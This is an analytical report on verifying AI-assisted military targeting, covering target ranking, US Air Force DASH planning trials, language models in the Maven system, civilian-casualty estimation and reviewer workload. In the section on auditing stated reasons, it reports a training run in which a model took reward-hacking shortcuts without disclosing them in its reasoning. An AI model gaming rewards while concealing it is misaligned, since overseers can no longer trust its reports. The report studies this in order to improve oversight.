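Human analysts also make mistakes, as Kabul shows, so the fair comparison is between AI and what the same force's analysts would do with the same information and time. B. thought the machine did better, because he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His argument has some force, since grief and anger can distort judgement. But one case is not enough to estimate a human error rate, and nobody has published a test of Lavender and human analysts on the same people. The nearest evidence is another internal audit reported by the Post, which found a language-processing tool less accurate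 than a human officer would have been.

Software that is more accurate than analysts can still make many more mistakes if it produces many more targets. Suppose analysts were wrong about 20 per cent of Kohavi's 50 targets a year, and software was wrong about 10 per cent of its 100 a day. The analysts would make ten mistakes a year and the software ten a day. A commander comparing them needs to know the number of errors as well as the error rate.

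People also decide how many errors to accept. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. Much of the testimony fits that view, since commanders chose the threshold, the definition of a militant and the amount of checking. But under such rules, an error rate that would matter little in a search tool becomes dangerous, so testing the software alone would not show whether the army should have used it this way.

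What the army would have done without the software also matters. In earlier wars, the only militants it bombed at home were senior commanders, so without Lavender, a junior militant, or a man mistaken for one, might not have been attacked at all. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that killing on this scale depended on AI. But he also cites a report that two days into the war, when told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don’t care about targets," and demanded that it bring down buildings. His government might therefore have bombed many of the same homes without Lavender, knowing even less about who lived in them.

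## Checking AI's proposals for targets, priorities and plans

After analysts have correctly identified a militant's house or a rocket workshop, someone still has to decide whether to strike it, when, and with what. Software now makes proposals on all three questions by ranking targets, matching weapons to them, and writing alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. These outputs belong to Devitt's imagining and reasoning roles.

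### How software ranks targets and builds plans

A simple way to rank targets is to score each one on several qualities and give some qualities more weight than others:

priority = (weight 1 × military value) + (weight 2 × urgency) + (weight 3 × ease of attack)

Suppose the workshop scores 9 out of 10 for value, 4 for urgency and 6 for ease, while a launcher parked in a field scores 6, 9 and 7. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the launcher comes first by 7.1 to 6.9. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the workshop comes first by 7.4 to 6.8. The weights should reflect the commander's priorities, but an officer who sees only the final ranking cannot tell whether it follows the commander's guidance or a developer's default setting. The weight on ease needs particular care, because it moves easy targets up the list even if hitting them achieves little.

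Software matches weapons to targets by assessing each available aircraft or missile against each target for range, fuel, arrival time and likely effect. CSIS describes an algorithm in the Maven Smart System that proposes and ranks the aircraft or missiles for a given strike. The same aircraft may rank first for two strikes, so the officer has to check that the matches work together as well as individually.

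A full course of action adds routes, refuelling, jamming and timing. An agent, a program that splits a goal into steps and runs a tool for each, can assemble such a plan. Its first step matters most because it limits the later ones. If the goal is to stop rocket fire on a town and the agent begins by listing the places where rockets are made, every later step will be about those places, and the plan will leave out better shelters for the town. A reviewer should therefore check how the agent divided up the goal before reading the finished plan.

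### Why no answer key exists

A commander carries out only one plan, so nobody learns how the others would have gone. The result is also weak evidence of the plan's quality, because chance events, such as the enemy moving that afternoon, can make a sound plan fail or a reckless one succeed.

Plans also involve trade-offs, such as between stopping the rockets a week sooner and keeping two pilots out of danger. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team that develops battle-planning tools, says the team now gives officers problems in which "there is no perfect answer".

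Testers get around this by asking experienced officers whether a plan would work. The officers can identify a plan that would fail, but their answers don't show whether the plans are ranked correctly, so the worst of ten workable plans may still be at the top of the list.

### Feasibility, law, aim and omissions

Feasibility comes closest to having a right answer. Whether the aircraft has enough fuel and whether its sensor can work through the forecast cloud are questions of fact, and the people who fly the aircraft and run the tankers can check them against their own current data. Planning staff who only reread the numbers in the software's own table have not made an independent check.

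The lawyer must examine the plan as well as the target, because a force can attack a lawful target in an unlawful way. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, it also requires them to pick the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The lawyer therefore needs to know the alternatives, such as stopping the trucks, which a list of three ways to bomb the workshop leaves out. The date of the legal advice also matters, because in a real war the rules of engagement can change between the writing of a plan and its approval. In an Air Force trial in July 2026, organisers changed the rules while crews were working.

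To check whether a plan serves the commander's aim, someone has to explain how hitting each target would advance it. Feldstein told O'Connor that current targeting systems mainly generate as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have confused hitting more targets with winning. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites a similar point by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who sees operational excellence in the Iran campaign but no "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the war's aims. Both criticisms apply more to the commanders than to the software, which ranks targets by whatever measure people give it. A simple precaution is to write down what success would look like for each target, such as "fewer than two rockets a night by Friday". If nobody can do this for a target, striking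 it probably does not serve the aim.

Omitted options are the hardest to check because they do not appear on the screen. In one 2025 trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander might read three of those 300, and nobody would see the rest, which the software filtered out. Officers can read ten of the rejected plans, picked at random, to see what the filter removes. Before they open the software's list, they can also write down the plan they would choose. The list should always include the option to wait.

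### Three plans with one false assumption

Suppose a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a border town before its schools reopen in ten days, and the software offers three plans:

| Rank | Plan | Stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bomb the workshop at night | 70% |
| 2 | Stop the trucks on the supply road | 60% |
| 3 | Cut the power line to the workshop | 50% |

The plans carry different risks and need different weapons, so the staff could spend a day comparing them. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 per cent. A commander willing to try each in turn seems to have a 94 per cent chance of success.

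But every plan relies on the unstated assumption that the group will stop firing rockets once it can no longer make them. The trucks have been bringing parts for about ten rockets a night, while the group has fired about four a night. After 30 nights, it should have around 180 finished rockets in store, enough for 45 days at the present rate. Even if the force destroyed the workshop, blocked the road and cut the power, rockets would still hit the town when the schools reopened.

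Even a modest doubt about the assumption should have changed the decision. If the staff had put the chance of a large store at 40 per cent, the chance of at least one plan working would have fallen from 94 to 56 per cent.

To find assumptions like this, the staff can complete the sentence "This works only if..." in as many ways as possible for each plan, then look for answers that all the plans share. Here the shared answer is that the group fires its rockets as fast as it makes them. Someone should then look for evidence against it. Asking the software for a fourth plan may not help, since it would probably start from the same understanding of the problem. Asking where the finished rockets go would help, because it leads to the missing option of finding where the group stores them. The town could also open its schools later.

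### The DASH experiments of 2025

The best public comparison of human and machine plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each round, companies and military programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building and testing planning tools with military crews, who worked on invented battles with unclassified data.

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
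|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US and Canadian staff, with company and Air Force programmers | Air Force crews and seven software teams | US, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams |
| Task | Recommend actions | Match weapons to targets | Write full courses of action |
| Time | Decisions seven times faster with AI | People about 16 minutes, AI about 8 seconds | People about 19 minutes, AI under a minute |
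| Options | Three times as many valid solutions with AI | People 3, AI 10 | No count published |
| Share that would have worked | No share published, but machine errors "on par" with human ones | 70% for one tool, with AI accuracy overall "on par" with people's | People 48%, best AI tool 97% |

CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* gives the date of the first round, and Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the results. The staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice from the first scenario may explain part of the gain.

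Two accounts of the second round seem to disagree about how accurate the AI was. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people. But according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the project said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. Both accounts can be true if many of the human plans were also unworkable. The official account gives no human success rate for that round, but it says that fixing one flaw would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 6,000 options are valid, 1,800 are not, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours.

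Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official figures for the third round, in which the best tool scored 97 per cent and people scored 48. Better software may account for some of the apparent jump from earlier rounds, but the rounds set different tasks, and 97 per cent is the best tool's score, not the average. The top score in a group tends to overstate a tool's ability because it partly reflects luck. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 per cent success rate and submitted 30 plans, the best of them would score about 93 per cent on average.

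The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the tool's developers had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second round, so organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield.

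The conditions put the human participants at a disadvantage. Organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Participants read about 20 pages of documents beforehand but often forgot or misremembered the details. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced staff do their usual work.

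DASH 3 is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can quickly produce workable plans for an unfamiliar problem. Current tools may well do better, because AI has improved greatly since 2025. But DASH 3 is much weaker evidence that a typical tool beats a practised staff. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

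The published results don't include how many of the machine's bad plans the crews caught, which is the most important figure for verification. A reviewer using the 97 per cent tool would see a bad plan about once in 33, and people tend to miss rare errors. One lieutenant in the third round called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them as a starting point is sensible if the officer can tell which 20 per cent is wrong.

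### Trials in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three tasks, with one company's tool recommending an action, a second choosing the weapon and a third writing the plan. In Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the tools. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says early trends showed much faster decisions but analysis was still under way. Neither article reports what share of the plans would have worked.

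That share matters more when tools are used in a chain, because errors add up. If the errors are unrelated, three tools that are each right 97 per cent of the time get all three steps right in about 91 per cent of plans. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, that falls to about 34 per cent.

A Space Force officer was in charge of a mixed crew in a further round, held in July according to a dated photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that researchers collected data on the crew's workload. Software measured each run as it happened, but the Air Force's account includes no figures for speed or quality. Nearly everything public about these trials comes from the Air Force's press office, which has an interest in their success.

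In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company Scale AI advertises the time its agents saved in Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, but gives no figure for the plans' quality.

### What language models do in the Maven Smart System

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's Claude proposed targets in the Iran campaign or only helped people find places to look at. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said that the system, with Claude embedded in it, helped with real-time targeting and with ranking targets. The Decoder adds, from the same reporting, that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave precise coordinates. The Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among Claude's uses, along with intelligence assessments and simulated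 battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

Other reports describe a smaller role for Claude. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Defense One, relying on Joshi, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that links Maven's other programs. On this account, Maven itself generates the targets, partly by cross-referencing military databases with public information, and could do so without Claude. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials have said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, which is consistent with either account of Claude's role.

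Iran's envoy to the United Nations made the strongest claim, alleging that Palantir's and Anthropic's systems selected about 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026). Iran is a party to the war and is unlikely to have seen the software at work. Even Anthropic may not know what its system did. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab school strike.

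Some of the disagreement may be about words. Suppose an officer asks Claude which sites near a port matter most. Claude runs one of Maven's ranking programs and lists the top ten with their coordinates. One witness could truthfully say that Claude suggested ten targets, and another that it only passed on a list. A "point of interest" can also become a target without new evidence if the next officer treats it as one.

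If Claude passed on another program's list, the officer can open that program's output and confirm that the names, order and coordinates match. If Claude ranked the targets itself, there may be no separate score to check, and the officer has only Claude's written reasons. A log of which program produced each part of the answer would show which of these happened for any given target. The military may keep such logs but has not published any.

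Language models probably do more in Maven than retrieve lists. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency said they had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the number of proposals grew fivefold and the number of staff stayed the same, each proposal would get a fifth of the checking time.

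Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved from Claude to other models months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok "way faster" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His comments about preference and speed don't show whether the models' proposals are sound.

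### Whether anyone can audit the stated reasons

A language model can give a paragraph of reasons for any proposal. It writes text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece to follow from what came before. Once it has written "strike the workshop first", it can naturally go on to argue for doing so, even though it might have put the workshop first because it was at the top of the list the officer pasted in. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can use that reasoning to reach the answer, but the text may still omit something that affected the result.

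Such a paragraph can persuade an officer even if every sentence in it is true. People usually check an argument by looking for mistakes in what it says, but here the fault is an omission. The officer confirms that the workshop is valuable, close and lightly defended, as the paragraph says, and approves a ranking that depended on none of those facts.

Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The fall in openly discussed shortcuts therefore does not prove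 that the model took fewer of them.

The percentages come from a single non-military run that contained a mistake, so they do not apply to targeting software. But the mechanism could apply to any model whose developers reward reasoning that looks good to a reader. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A force buying a model should ask whether the vendor follows the same rule.

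Reviewers can audit an agent's actions more reliably than its explanation. Ordinary software can log which records the agent opened, which tools it ran and what they returned. If the agent writes that it considered a clinic but the log shows it never opened the no-strike list, the reviewer knows it did not check the clinic against that list. The log cannot show how much each record influenced the agent's proposal.

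To learn that, reviewers can change an input and run the request again. Suppose the model ranks stopping the trucks above bombing the workshop "because of the nearby clinic". A reviewer removes the clinic from a test copy of the data. If the model now ranks bombing first, the clinic probably mattered. If the order stays the same, the clinic was probably not decisive, unless another reason was enough alone. The reviewer should also change things that ought not to matter, such as the order in which the request lists the options. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, each version needs perhaps ten runs. Running them all takes too long when a launcher is about to drive away, so a force should do most of this testing before the model reaches the operations room.

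## Checking estimates of harm to civilians

A plan to bomb the workshop also needs an estimate of how many civilians the bomb would kill or injure, including patients in the clinic two doors away. Software has long helped estimate the bomb's physical effects. The number of people in the clinic tonight is a simpler quantity but often harder to check.

### How analysts build the estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method, which has five levels. The current version dates from July 2024, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) has the same five levels.

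An analyst first draws a hazard area around the target, using a published radius for the weapon. The radius combines the reach of the warhead's main effects with the distance by which the weapon may miss. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more specific data and usually puts more restrictions on the weapon.

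A "low" estimate still allows for some risk. At the first three levels, it means that an unprotected person standing just outside the hazard area has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The fourth level accounts for how nearby buildings are constructed, because the method assumes that collapsing structures and debris are the main cause of injury to people indoors.

Only the fifth level estimates a number of people:

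expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half of the hazard area reaches, and 1 for people closer in or outdoors. The number of people usually comes from a table of typical day and night figures for homes, schools, hospitals and other kinds of building. Analysts can replace a typical figure with current intelligence if they have it.

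Computer models and weapons tests supply the radii, and a program called DCIDE helps analysts make the estimate using imagery. This is mostly conventional software, but Jessica Dorsey notes in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that AI models can also feed into these estimates.

American analysts learn the method in a five-day course and must score at least 80 per cent in each of two exams. They can take the practical exam with a calculator or an electronic worksheet, and those who use a calculator get 15 more minutes. The school does not test the one-hour lesson on automated estimates, which comes after the exams. Graduates should therefore be able to redo a program's calculation by hand and find a wrong dimension or table entry, but passing does not show that they can tell when the program itself has gone wrong.

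The method also does not cover weapons that malfunction, passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, or secondary explosions, such as those of munitions stored at the target. This last omission matters a great deal for a rocket workshop. The more certain analysts are that the building is full of rockets, the less they should trust an estimate that counts only the bomb's effects.

### When the occupancy figure is hours old

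Suppose the clinic has 6,000 square feet of floor space on two storeys, and half of that space is in the outer half of the hazard area. At six in the evening, an analyst has good intelligence that 12 people are inside, or two per 1,000 square feet. The estimate is 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 casualties, which the method rounds up to 2.

By eleven, families fleeing fighting in a nearby village have taken shelter in the clinic, which now holds 60 people. The estimate should be 3 × 10 × 0.25 = 7.5, rounded up to 8. The bomb, the building and the formula are the same, but the expected harm before rounding is five times as high.

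To check the estimate, someone has to find out when the count was made and get a new count. A second analyst who only repeats the six o'clock calculation will get 2 again, because the arithmetic was correct. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call these estimates "perishable" and warn staff never to present them as a precise "casualty count". An officer who sees only "2" on a screen gets neither warning. Showing the time of the count beside the number, along with the estimate for a full building, would help.

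A first strike can make an estimate of harm to civilians out of date. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) of the American research organisation CNA, describes second strikes in Afghanistan that hit people who had come to help after the first. Forces ordered the second strikes because the first had not achieved its aim, but their new estimates of civilian harm were inadequate.

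### Testing the forecast

The casualty estimate is a forecast, so a force can compare it with what happened. One strike says little, since an estimate of 2 can be reasonable even if nobody is hurt. Over many strikes, a simple measure is:

forecast ratio = total civilian casualties found afterwards ÷ total forecast

If 50 strikes had a combined forecast of 100 civilian casualties and investigators found 180, the ratio of casualties found to casualties forecast is 1.8, and the forecasts were much too low. Even a method that is right on average across all proposed targets would probably have a ratio above 1 for the strikes carried out, because commanders are more likely to approve strikes with low estimates, and some of those estimates are low by mistake. Investigators also have to search thoroughly, because any casualties they miss lower the ratio and can make forecasts that were too low seem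 accurate.

Sources disagree about how far the United States checks its estimates against the results of real operations. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that models for estimating collateral damage are not calibrated against those results. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon maintains that it routinely updates its method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Both could be true if the updates improve the weapon radii but not the figures for how many people are inside buildings. Defense Daily reports an argument that recalibration would help commanders too, because estimates that are too high can hold back a strike needlessly.

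Feedback of this kind has worked without AI. From 2009, CNA analysts studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan during the war, and commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. In January 2011, the analysts told the headquarters that the rate of harm was rising in several types of operation. The headquarters made changes, and the rate fell again. Other things in the war were also changing, so the analysis may not explain all of the decline.

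### Why proportionality has no numerical answer

Reviewers can measure the error in a casualty forecast, but not in a judgment about proportionality. The law forbids harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but it does not specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Two commanders can both accept a forecast of eight casualties and still disagree about whether destroying a workshop justifies them.

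French doctrine separates estimating harm to civilians from weighing it against military advantage. The French armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) says the estimate helps the decision-maker weigh the risk against the expected advantage. A person must still do the weighing, and must include harm that the casualty formula does not count, such as damage to a clinic or the loss of a town's water supply.

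At this step, American forces have used a limit called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate of civilian casualties was above it, the decision normally had to go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. With a value of 5, a local commander with the authority to strike could have approved the attack on the workshop using the six o'clock estimate but not the eleven o'clock one. A strike below the value could still be unlawful. Two casualties could be excessive if the workshop is nearly empty, and the duty to take precautions would still apply if waiting until morning could avoid them. The Pentagon had removed the values from its doctrine by 2018.

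Reviewers can still check how a commander reached the judgment. They can ask what the strike would achieve, which alternatives the commander considered, and whether the judgment would change if the casualty estimate doubled. If it would, the staff should get a new count before anyone approves the strike.

### Dorsey's argument and the reply

Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that software can reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside the ethical and legal reasoning that the law requires. In Dorsey's account, armed forces were already turning difficult judgments into thresholds and statistics, such as the cut-off value, before they used AI. AI lets them do this faster and on a larger scale, and makes the results look more precise than they are. A commander could then approve an unlawful strike because the numbers seem to justify it.

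People tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect called anchoring. A commander who has read an estimate of 2 civilian casualties may treat a later report of families in a clinic as a small correction. Commanders also weigh expected casualties, given as a number, against military advantage, which may be given only as a phrase such as "degrades rocket production". The phrase is much harder to question than the number.

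Lewis and Ilachinski found that in most of the cases they reviewed, the people who decided to strike had not expected any civilian harm, so they cannot have weighed it properly, however good their legal reasoning was. This finding could support the reply that unaided judgment is worse than software, but it is better evidence that existing practice was poor, because many of these forces already had formal methods for estimating harm.

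Another argument for stating a number is that people can challenge it. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that cut-off values were "critical" because they forced a conversation about which civilian casualties were acceptable. A lawyer has little to question if a commander says only that the risk is "acceptable", but given an estimate of two civilian casualties, the lawyer can ask who counted the people in the clinic and when.

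There is also a legal argument for using AI. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the view that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians includes trying to use tools such as AI to give planners more information. Dorsey accepts that AI can sometimes help protect civilians, so the disagreement is narrower than it first seems.

The reply is convincing about the forecast, because a force that refuses to write down a casualty estimate cannot learn that its estimates are too low. Dorsey's argument is stronger about the judgment that follows, though it is a legal argument and not an experiment on commanders. A sensible way to respect both arguments is for the commander to write down the expected military advantage, specifically enough to be disputed, before seeing the casualty estimate. The estimate can still influence the commander's judgment,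 but the commander can no longer adjust the expected advantage to fit it.

### What 2,000 incidents showed

The best evidence on what estimates miss comes from CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm over two decades, in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The work grew out of studies of friendly fire. Larry Lewis and colleagues reconstructed incidents from investigation reports, operational records and outside sources, then looked for recurring causes.

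In about half the cases in which American forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, they had mistaken a civilian target for a military one. Their commanders had assumed that the civilians died because they were near a real military target. Neither a collateral damage estimate nor a more precise bomb protects against this kind of mistake. The estimate covers the people around the target and is made on the assumption that the target is correct.

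When the target was real, the harm usually came from something the force had not foreseen. Some civilians were inside buildings that staff believed were empty. Others walked or drove into the area just before the strike, which was one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations. Drone operators often zoom in during the last moments, so they are less likely to see someone approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

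A second look can be enough to prevent a mistake. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road that troops often used and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to look from another angle and found that the figures were children.

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts the incidents into 12 pathways and concludes that AI could at least partly reduce the harm from each. That conclusion comes from matching causes to technologies, not from trials.

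### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four uses of AI as starting points. These tools would direct attention to a specific reason for doubt, which is often easy to check, whereas most military AI gives people more possible targets to verify. If software marks a person walking towards a targeted workshop, the crew can check the video to see whether someone is there. Checking a false alarm may take only seconds, though in that time the force could miss its chance to strike a fleeting target.

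| Warning | What the software would do | Public evidence of use | What could be wrong when there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People entering the area | Watch the whole scene while the crew watches the target | Detectors exist, but Lewis and Ilachinski report no trial of this warning | People are indoors, under trees or outside the camera's view |
| Change since the estimate | Compare the estimate's images with new ones | A proposal; in 2022 there was no standard tool for it | The first image was already misread, or the change is under a roof |
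| A mix-up between objects | Check that the vehicle on screen is the one the force first identified | A proposal | The force has followed the right vehicle but misjudged who is in it |
| Protected symbols | Look for signs such as a red cross or red crescent | Australian forces have run field experiments, which CNA says showed it was useful | The building has no symbol, or the sensor cannot show it |

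No military is known to use any of these as a dedicated tool for protecting civilians. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to field equipment for that purpose, and in 2026 Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for it. General detectors such as Maven's may already do some of the same work.

Symbol recognition is the simplest of the four, but modern targeting sensors often work in infrared, which makes coloured signs hard to see. A symbol also doesn't prove that a building is protected, because a fighter can paint a red cross on a weapons store. Treating a building without a symbol as a legitimate target is the more dangerous error, since most schools and homes have none. CNA describes a partial remedy that USAID, the American aid agency, was developing in 2023. It would let aid groups send the locations of their sites directly to military systems.

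Detecting change depends on the older image being right. At the Minab school, the dividing wall was probably already in the outdated image, so comparing that image with a new one might have shown nothing to flag.

Lewis and Ilachinski also considered whether AI could have prevented the Kabul strike of August 2021. They suggest that software could have warned of the family in the courtyard and paused the attack. It could also have recorded places that pointed to an innocent explanation, such as the aid organisation's office where the driver stopped. American analysts tracked visits to suspected enemy sites but had no similar process for civilian ones. Recording civilian sites is the most promising idea, because it would have addressed the mistake about who the driver was. A warning about swapped vehicles would not have been triggered, since the drone was following the same car. Poor video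 would have limited the software as well as the crew. Marguiles notes that the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the error.

A warning also has to arrive while the crew can still stop the attack or steer the weapon away. In many of the incidents, someone noticed the civilians too late. Testers should measure how many seconds of warning the software gives, as well as how many people it detects.

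Tests of the software should also measure how it affects the crew's own searching. Suppose civilians enter the area before 10 out of 100 strikes, and crews working alone notice them in time in six of those cases. If crews keep searching as before and the software catches half of the other four cases, two go unnoticed. But if crews rely on the software and stop searching, and it catches half of all ten, five go unnoticed, one more than without the software.

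## Organising the checks under time pressure

How carefully a force can check its targets depends on how many each reviewer handles. AI can raise that number by letting a smaller staff do the work and by letting the force strike more targets in a day.

### What the tempo figures count

The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In a 2022 exercise, about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure appears to come from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it, it counts the people needed to carry out the targeting cycle, not targets or mistakes. It compares an exercise with a real war, and it covers the Army's targeting cycle, which focuses on artillery and missile fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the cycle for air strikes significantly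 more complex.

The best-known figure for the pace of strikes is the 1,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that they worked from a target list Central Command had long maintained, so the figure doesn't show how many targets AI found or people checked that day. The pace later fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total for the first 96 hours at 2,000 in a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic. The second thousand therefore took about three days.

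It is unclear how much of this speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports only that Maven is assumed to have been central to the pace. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time to synchronise targeting across the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The figure in seconds therefore probably refers to single steps.

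Nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets. The two famous figures come from different settings, so they do not show that 20 people checked 1,000 targets. But a hypothetical staff of 20 can still show the choices a force faces. If 20 reviewers each worked one 12-hour shift without a break, they would have 14,400 minutes in total.

| How the invented staff uses its 14,400 minutes | Result for 1,000 targets |
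|---|---|
| One check of every target | 14.4 minutes per target |
| Two checks of every target | 7.2 minutes per check |
| An hour for each of the 100 hardest targets | 9.3 minutes for each of the other 900 |
| Half an hour for every target | 480 targets checked, 520 left over |

Giving the hardest targets an hour each is better than giving every target 14.4 minutes, provided someone can tell which ones are hard. A radar station in the desert may need five minutes, while an office block beside a naval base may need the full hour.

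### Which steps need a person

Jesse Crifasi, a retired targeting officer from the 82nd Airborne Division, regards time as the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting. But in an essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that doctrine must also specify the points where humans must intervene. He wants AI to assist, not replace, the people who apply the rules of engagement and judge proportionality and military necessity.

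Those are the right decisions to leave to people, but they all come late. A lawyer who carefully applies the rules of engagement to the workshop will not discover that the objects labelled rocket tubes are drainpipes. A force also needs a person to check each claim that later steps will assume is true, such as the label on an object, the identity of a man or the date of a record. The invented staff could make three such checks on every target, with only 4.8 minutes for each. It could save some time by leaving mechanical steps, such as formatting orders, to ordinary software.

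The case for early checks rests on accidents and on the way errors pass from one program to the next, not on trials that compared different arrangements. A force can still find gaps in its checks from its own work. If officers keep rejecting targets at final approval because of wrong labels, the check on labels is missing or too weak.

Some judgements need a person because no rule settles them. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how British doctrine divides the work between a legal adviser, who considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser, who considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose the help of local people who supply intelligence. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements must remain human before they fully integrate the software. This is sensible because staff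 in the middle of a campaign will find it hard to add a step that slows everyone down.

### Warnings and holds

A dismissible warning lets the user carry on after reading it, as commanders did before the Minab strike. A hold prevents a strike on the target until someone completes a specific task, such as looking at a current image. Holds are safer for serious problems, though a commander who can bypass a warning may also be able to order staff to lift a hold.

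Holding targets for extra review can take little time if few are held. In the earlier example, comparing 1,000 targets with public maps produced 114 flags, which took 19 hours to review at ten minutes each. Spending those hours on flags would reduce the hypothetical staff's average time for the ordinary check only from 14.4 to 13.3 minutes. If the comparison wrongly flagged half of the genuine military sites instead of a tenth, the 506 holds would take 84 hours, more than a third of the shift's staff time, and staff would soon look for ways to bypass them.

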